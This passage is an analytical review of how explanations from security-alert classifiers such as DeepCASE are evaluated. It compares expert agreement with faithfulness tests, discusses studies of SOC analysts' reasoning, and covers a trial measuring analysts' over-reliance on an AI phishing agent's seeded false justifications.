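It is also unclear whether the comparison included alerts that DeepCASE had left unclassified. The similarity plot has a curve for each dataset, including the unfiltered one, and its axis label includes "Interesting Alerts". In this SOC, an interesting alert is one worth escalating, so the term covers incident alerts whether or not DeepCASE classified them.

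Suppose the comparison covered only the classified alerts. DeepCASE classified about five incident alerts per run on the unfiltered data, so five runs would yield about 25 vectors, perhaps from the same few alerts each time, while the curve for heavy tuning would contain about 2,200. The "30%" of unfiltered vectors with very low similarity would then be seven or eight vectors. Such a comparison could not reliably show the effect of tuning.

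It seems more likely that all the incident alerts counted, since the expert rated hundreds of contexts. If so, about 99% of the explanations on unfiltered data were for alerts that DeepCASE had passed to an analyst without classifying them as incidents or non-incidents. It may have passed some of them on because of low confidence, which is its own signal that the weights are unreliable. Poor agreement on those alerts would be unsurprising, and it would do limited harm because the analyst would have no automatic label to misunderstand.

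In that case, the average could rise with tuning just because DeepCASE classified more alerts. Suppose explanations of classified alerts always averaged 0.8 and those of unclassified alerts 0.5. The overall average could then rise from 0.50 on the unfiltered data to 0.72 with heavy tuning, even though the explanations of classified alerts had not improved. Separate curves for classified and unclassified alerts would show whether this happened.

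The ratings also leave out the most common kind of explanation. On the unfiltered data, DeepCASE labelled about 19.3 million alerts per run as non-incidents, and the experts rated none of the contexts of these alerts. Teuwen and colleagues understandably limited the ratings to incidents because the dataset was so large, but a sample of a few hundred dismissed alerts would have been manageable. A SOC that uses DeepCASE as a filter needs to know whether it dismisses alerts for good reasons, and the incident ratings provide little evidence of that.

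### Better weights or cleaner contexts?

Switching off a noisy rule changes the training data, but it can also remove that rule's alerts from the contexts the expert rates. As Teuwen and colleagues note, frequent alerts can push relevant ones out of a context of limited length, so tuning may bring earlier steps of an attack back into the context. Either change would help an analyst even if the network got no better at telling relevant events from irrelevant ones.

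In an invented context of ten events, three are of the type that the expert marks, and the other seven belong to three noisy types with three, two and two events. Equal weights would score 0.59 against this expert. If tuning removed the noisy type with three events and one of those with two, and no older events took their places, equal weights would score 0.83. If tuning removed all the noise, they would score 1.00, even though no attention had been learned.

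The settings don't support the simplest version of this worry, that tuning just made the contexts shorter. The maximum length was 15 events for both the unfiltered data and heavy tuning, 10 for light tuning and 20 for moderate. A context can contain fewer events than the maximum, though, and the time limit also varied, from one day for the unfiltered data to a week for heavy tuning and a month for light tuning. According to Teuwen and colleagues, tuning reduced the number of event types but made the contexts more varied across the dataset. They don't report how many types occur within a single incident's context, which is the important number for cosine similarity.

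Tuning may even have left the contexts of the incident alerts almost unchanged. Teuwen and colleagues compare the replayed traffic to a new device joining the network. Each context covers a single machine, and all 616 replayed alerts turned out to be attack-related. So if the attacked machines appeared in the data only during the replays, their contexts would contain only attack alerts, with no background noise for tuning to remove. Any improvement would then have to come from the different training data and settings, which would reflect better on the attention weights. But if the replays used the addresses of machines that were already active, those machines' ordinary alerts would be mixed in, and tuning would have cleaned the contexts. The description of the replays fits the first case somewhat better, but it doesn't rule out the second.

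The control datasets might have answered the question, but Teuwen and colleagues did not use them for the explanations. They say that the contexts could contain different events and would need new ratings for every run. That objection is fair for the control that removed individual alerts, but weaker for the one that removed non-incident series at random. This second control removed only whole series and never an incident, so, as described, it should have left the incident contexts much as they were in the unfiltered data, apart from the changed limits on length and time. Many of the expert's existing ratings could then have been reused. If the explanations had improved with this control too, cleaner contexts could not have been the reason.

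### Missing baselines and ablations

Teuwen and colleagues did not compare DeepCASE's scores with those of equal weights. This is the most damaging omission, because without that comparison readers can't tell how much of a similarity of 0.75 comes from attention and how much from the make-up of the contexts. Equal weights, shuffled weights and the rule that picks the most recent event could be scored against the existing ratings without more work from the experts. If tuning improved the scores of equal weights as much as DeepCASE's, the improvement would come from the data. If tuning widened DeepCASE's lead over equal weights, the claim that it helps DeepCASE's explanations would be much stronger.

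They also did no ablation, and their use of the word "correctness" needs care because the similarities measure plausibility, not faithfulness. With heavy tuning, DeepCASE correctly labelled an average of 441 incident alerts per run. For each of these, researchers could replace the event type with the most attention, recompute the weights and see whether the label changed, then do the same with the type that the expert rated highest. If only the first replacement changed the label, the weights would be correctly showing that DeepCASE relied on events the expert considered less important. The explanation would still fail the comparison with the expert's ratings.

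Anyone running such a test would also have to state which weights they used. Teuwen and colleagues compare the expert's ratings with DeepCASE's total attention but do not discuss the attention query, so the expert may have been checking the weights used for grouping rather than those used to predict the next event.

Teuwen and colleagues have archived an anonymised copy of the data and their code, and offer to share them on request. A reanalysis should therefore be possible, but it would also need the expert ratings, which their description of the archive does not mention.

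Later publications address other questions. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) studied how people write detection rules, using 3,146 valid rules from workshops with students and SOC professionals. Experience made little difference to the quality of the rules, and participants had trouble writing rules that worked beyond the examples they could test against. These findings are relevant to where noisy alerts come from, but not to whether DeepCASE explains them well. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists two limitations of DeepCASE, neither of which concerns the quality of its explanations: it is difficult to start without labelled clusters, and attackers might insert misleading events.

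## How reliable human judgements are as a standard

Teuwen and colleagues used one expert's ratings as the standard for DeepCASE's explanations, although their two experts disagreed sharply on about a fifth of the contexts they both rated. Two experts who agree can still both be wrong about what caused an alert. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, compared analysts' reasons with causes the SOC had already established. They searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study that had asked SOC staff to judge alerts and justify their decisions, and it included four analysts.

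### Right decisions without the right reasons

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases built from alarms the SOC had handled weeks before. The analysts had their usual tools, including a database that describes each machine's role, but no AI. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and to write down why.

Three researchers then judged the written reasons. They accepted a reason if it showed an understanding of the alarm or would be useful to another analyst. They rejected reasons that only repeated the alert's name, such as "Suspected Botnet", and any reason given for a wrong decision. The researchers agreed on 82% of their first judgements.

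| Case | Type of alarm | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. But only 39% of their explanations gave the actual root cause. That figure is 22 valid explanations out of the 57 that came with a correct decision. (The last column adds up to 23, so the paper's totals differ by one answer.)

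The 83% accuracy is less impressive given that an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. One of the official answers is also in doubt. Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connectivity check as a trivial false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm, because the machine should never have made those connections. If the footnote is right, only 54 of the 72 decisions (75%) were correct.

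Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided the analysts more than explicit reasoning. This fits the case of the developers' traffic, where 11 analysts were right but only one gave a valid reason, and some confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal. But the analysts had about five minutes per case, and the researchers accept that some may have known the reason and worded it badly. "It looked normal" may also be an honest account of how an analyst decided, even though it does not identify the cause. The researchers checked the analysts' judgements about the alarm but not their accounts of their own thinking.

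The 39% is not an error rate for ratings like those Teuwen and colleagues collected, because writing an explanation requires finding the cause and putting it into words, while rating events only requires recognising the relevant ones. An analyst who can't explain why some traffic is harmless might still point to the right log entry, or might give the highest rating to whatever looks most alarming. Nobody has measured how often the latter happens.

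The results do show that a correct decision can rest on poor reasoning, so an evaluator can't find reliable raters just by picking the most accurate analysts. Experience and confidence didn't reliably predict good reasoning either. One participant with over ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good explanations. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the machine database. Many of the others complained that information was missing when it was available to them.

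A rating study could allow for this by including some alerts with a known cause, without telling the raters which ones. Raters who regularly missed the known causes would be a poor standard for the remaining alerts.

### When experts judge explanations

Bhusal and colleagues showed one expert several methods' explanations for the anomalous HDFS sequence described earlier. The expert had more than ten years' experience and knew these logs well, but needed help reading the table of explanations. About half the methods gave credit to the routine first message, which surprised the expert, who thought it should not have appeared in the explanations at all. The expert thought the top choice should have been the message that a process was terminating, but allowed that the answer might differ on other data. This is one person's opinion of one sequence, and none of the methods used attention.

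A second expert, who builds defences against malware, looked at explanations of a detector for malicious PDF files. This expert would use only the methods that ranked the average position of the images in the file as the top feature. Choosing an explanation method this way is risky because, if a detector had learned something foolish, the expert would reject the methods that revealed it and keep any that happened to look sensible.

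The same expert was interested in a feature that SHAP had ranked highly but the expert had never considered a sign of malware. An evaluator who scored agreement with the expert would have marked SHAP down for it. SHAP's scores correlated poorly with measured effects in the same paper, so the high ranking may have been a mistake, but only a test on the detector could show whether it was.

Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, measured both agreement and faithfulness. They trained a recurrent network to sort alerts from a university security operations centre in Estonia into important and irrelevant ones. Analysts there named five features that determine an alert's importance, such as how often its detection rule fires. The researchers explained 2,000 of the network's decisions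 with four attribution methods, which again did not include attention.

In the table, "agreement" is the share of the analysts' five features that a method also placed in its top five. "Faithfulness correlation" measures how well the scores of random sets of features match the change in output when those features are replaced with neutral values. "Monotonicity" is a second faithfulness measure, based on how the output responds as features are added.

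| Method | Agreement with analysts | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.68 | 0.76 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 74% |

The network had about 40 features, so a random ranking would score around 0.12 for agreement, and all four methods scored much higher. Agreement and faithfulness correlation ranked the methods in the same order, which is some evidence that explanations can do well on both. However, integrated gradients ranked second on monotonicity, after ranking last on the other two measures.

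The network was also an unusually favourable case, because it classified over 99% of the test alerts correctly and had learned from human labels. If the labellers relied on the five features, the network probably does too, and faithful explanations would then agree with the analysts.

The analysts named the five features once, for alerts in general, so Kalakoti and colleagues could not test whether an explanation identified the features that mattered in a particular alert.

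### Human highlights in text

Text classification allows much larger comparisons, because researchers have collected thousands of texts in which people marked the words or sentences that justify a label. The *ERASER* benchmark combines seven such datasets, and their human markings are fairly reliable. In the six datasets where more than one person marked the same texts, agreement between people ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

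The benchmark paper also compares attention, gradients and LIME on the same models. The table gives results for the five datasets where the classifier combined BERT with a recurrent network. "Agreement" is the precision-recall area described earlier, and "fall" is the average drop in the predicted label's probability after deleting the highest-ranked words.

| Task | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Fall: attention | Fall: LIME | Fall: random |
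|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Pairs of sentences | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, reading comprehension and common-sense questions, attention agreed with people better than LIME or gradients did. But it was the least faithful of the three methods, judged by how much deleting each method's top-ranked words affected the model's output. On the other two tasks, LIME agreed best with people and was also the most faithful. Agreement with people therefore doesn't reliably identify the most faithful method.

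LIME has an advantage in this test because it learns its scores from deletions, which the test also uses. But that advantage doesn't explain attention's poor results, because on everything except film reviews, deleting the words attention ranked highest had little more effect than deleting random words.

Attention also had the highest agreement on the two datasets of long documents, but those scores are suspicious. On reports of medical trials, it scored 0.506 against 0.014 for a random ranking, even though deleting the words it ranked highest had no effect on the output. Some ways of calculating the area under the precision-recall curve give about 0.5 when nearly all the weights are tied, which may explain this score.

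People's behaviour could serve as a standard instead of their stated reasons. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared a sentiment classifier's attention with recordings of readers' eye movements. With four words per sentence taken from each, about 50% matched on one dataset and 40% on another, more than with random weights. But readers also look longer at words that are long or unfamiliar, so these recordings don't show which words decided a reader's opinion.

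Developers can also train attention to match human highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained both to label posts and to attend to the words that people had marked. Placing more emphasis on matching the marked words improved agreement between attention and the human highlights and hardly affected accuracy. In a deletion test, the classifier matched or beat other attention-based models but did worse than a BERT model explained with LIME. After such training, agreement with human highlights is no longer independent evidence, because the developers have optimised for it.

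Human highlights also do not reliably contain what a model needs. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), how well a model could classify a text from the highlighted words alone did not predict whether training on those highlights would improve the model. In medicine, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) assumes that experts' highlighted reasons for a cancer diagnosis are all highly plausible, and tests only whether they are enough for the model. That assumption is worth checking too, since so many SOC analysts gave poor reasons for good decisions.

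### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation could be useful or harmful whatever its agreement score. To find out which, researchers have to watch people use it, and in security they seldom do. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) found that 58% of the work it reviewed aimed to help users make decisions. Only 14% included a user study, with a median of eight participants.

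In *Too Much to Trust?*, the largest study of SOC staff, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) collected opinions through a survey of 248 people who work with alerts and interviews with 24. During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary and a recommended next step, and they rarely mentioned using charts of feature scores. They also wanted to know how one alert related to others, which a list of percentages doesn't show.

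Participants were willing to accept the output of a less accurate AI as long as its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a concern when showing attention weights to analysts, because an unfaithful explanation can easily seem relevant and might persuade them to trust a wrong label.

Rastogi and colleagues also briefly describe a simulated security operations centre in which analysts handled ten alerts. The average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes when explanations were adapted to each analyst's role. But they don't give the number of participants. They also don't say whether the decisions were correct, and faster triage is no benefit if the analysts are just accepting the AI's verdict sooner.

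Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured analysts' decisions. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own AI agent, which judges emails that employees have reported as phishing. Security analysts each sorted 25 emails. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with its justification, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent.

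The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. He took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification written for a similar harmless email, making sure that no detail obviously conflicted. The table shows how often the analysts made the wrong decision when they saw these false but plausible explanations.

| Agent's verdict | Errors with the agent | Errors without it |
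|---|---|---|
| Harmless email, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious email, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious email, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless email, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an email, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the threat. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, but that having them review the emails it clears is of little use.

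The analysts had some reason to rely on the agent. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and each queue contained 19 correctly cleared emails and one wrongly cleared one. On these emails, the group with the agent raised about four fewer false alarms per queue but missed 0.29 more malicious emails. That is a good trade if missing a malicious email does less harm than about 14 false alarms, but missing a serious attack would do far more.

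The trial can't show how much of the harm came from the false explanation, because analysts saw it together with the verdict. They also saw the emails in a different order from the control group, with the flagged ones first. To separate these effects, a trial would need one group that sees verdicts without explanations and another that sees genuine explanations, with the emails in the same order for both. For attention weights, a further group could see the model's weights shuffled among the events. If analysts did equally well with shuffled weights, the real weights would not be helping them.

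Some designers try to avoid over-reliance by withholding the tool's verdict. In a user study of *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool for investigating intrusion alerts, participants saw evidence for and against each type of attack but no recommendation. Attention weights don't suit this format because they are never negative.

Another approach is to ask for a decision first and show the explanation afterwards. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports an experiment that counted how often people changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. The count is informative only if the researchers also record whether each change was for the better. Otherwise, an explanation that led analysts to abandon correct decisions would be rated as good because it was influential.

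### The argument over agreement

Jacovi and Goldberg and the *ERASER* paper both argue against using agreement as a test of faithfulness, because people's agreement with a list of events does not show that the model relied on them. The imagined classifier that relies on printer events might put its attention on the domain visit that any analyst would mark. Its agreement score would be excellent, and the analyst would have no warning that it might miss an attack from a different machine.

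Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The model may have used poor evidence, which the weights correctly show, or it may have used good evidence while the weights highlight something else. The expert may also have overlooked something, which the field study suggests is common enough to take seriously.

Defenders of expert ratings can reply that triage doesn't always require a faithful explanation. An analyst with hundreds of alerts needs to know where to look first, and a list of highlighted events saves time if those events are usually worth investigating, whether or not the model used them. This is a fair defence of the list as a search aid, but the developer should then describe it as "events worth checking" rather than as the reason for the label, and should show that it works better than a simpler list, such as the most recent or the rarest events.

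Their other argument is that comparing explanations with expert opinion can expose a model that uses the wrong evidence. Warnecke and colleagues did find such models, but their grounds for believing the odd explanations came from removal tests. If the explanation method were unfaithful, engineers might spend weeks repairing a fault that the detector didn't have. Experts can therefore identify a model's bad reasons only after another test has shown that the model uses them.

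Critics and defenders of human judgements are mostly answering different questions. Critics are right that agreement with raters can't replace a test of faithfulness, but somebody still has to judge a faithful explanation, as defenders point out. Ablation can show that a classifier relied on a printer event, but only someone who knows the network can say that this is a bad sign.

### Rating and ablating the same alerts

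Researchers can answer both questions by running the replacement test suggested earlier for DeepCASE on expert-rated alerts. The table shows what each result would mean for the event with the most attention.

| | Expert marked the event | Expert did not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing it changes the label | The model used a reason that the expert accepts | The model depended on something the expert would not have used |
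| Replacing it does not change the label | The explanation looks right but may be misleading about the model | The explanation has failed both tests |

In an invented example, two classifiers each label 100 alerts. For each classifier, the expert had marked the event with the highest attention weight in 70 alerts, so the two have the same agreement score. Replacing that event changes the label in 60 of those 70 alerts for the first classifier, but in only 10 for the second. Analysts would find the two sets of explanations equally convincing, but only the first set usually identifies something the label depended on.

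In the other 30 alerts, the same test would tell engineers whether to examine the model or distrust the weights first.

Several events may carry the same evidence, so researchers should also replace all the events the expert marked and, in a separate run, all the unmarked ones. If the label stays the same when the marked events are replaced, the model didn't need the evidence the expert relied on. This comparison doesn't use attention weights, so it tests the classifier even when its explanations are unreliable. Large replacements can produce unnatural sequences, so researchers should also replace the same number of randomly chosen events for comparison.

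Pairing the results would also show whether agreement predicts faithfulness for individual alerts. Kalakoti and colleagues had both scores for the same 2,000 alerts but compared only each method's averages. A method can have high averages on both even if its most plausible explanations are no more faithful than the rest. An analyst needs to know whether the explanation for the alert on the screen is faithful, so the relationship across individual alerts matters more than the averages.

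This division of labour also saves analysts' time, since a computer can run ablations on thousands of alerts without them. It makes little sense to spend that time on ratings as an indirect test of something ablations test directly. A SOC could run ablations on all its alerts and ask experts to rate a sample that includes extra cases where the label depended on an unusual event.

Some of the rated alerts should come from staged attacks, such as those Teuwen and colleagues replayed. When the model relies on one event and the expert marks another, a record of the attack can show which event was part of it. Without that record, the evaluator would have to assume the expert was right.
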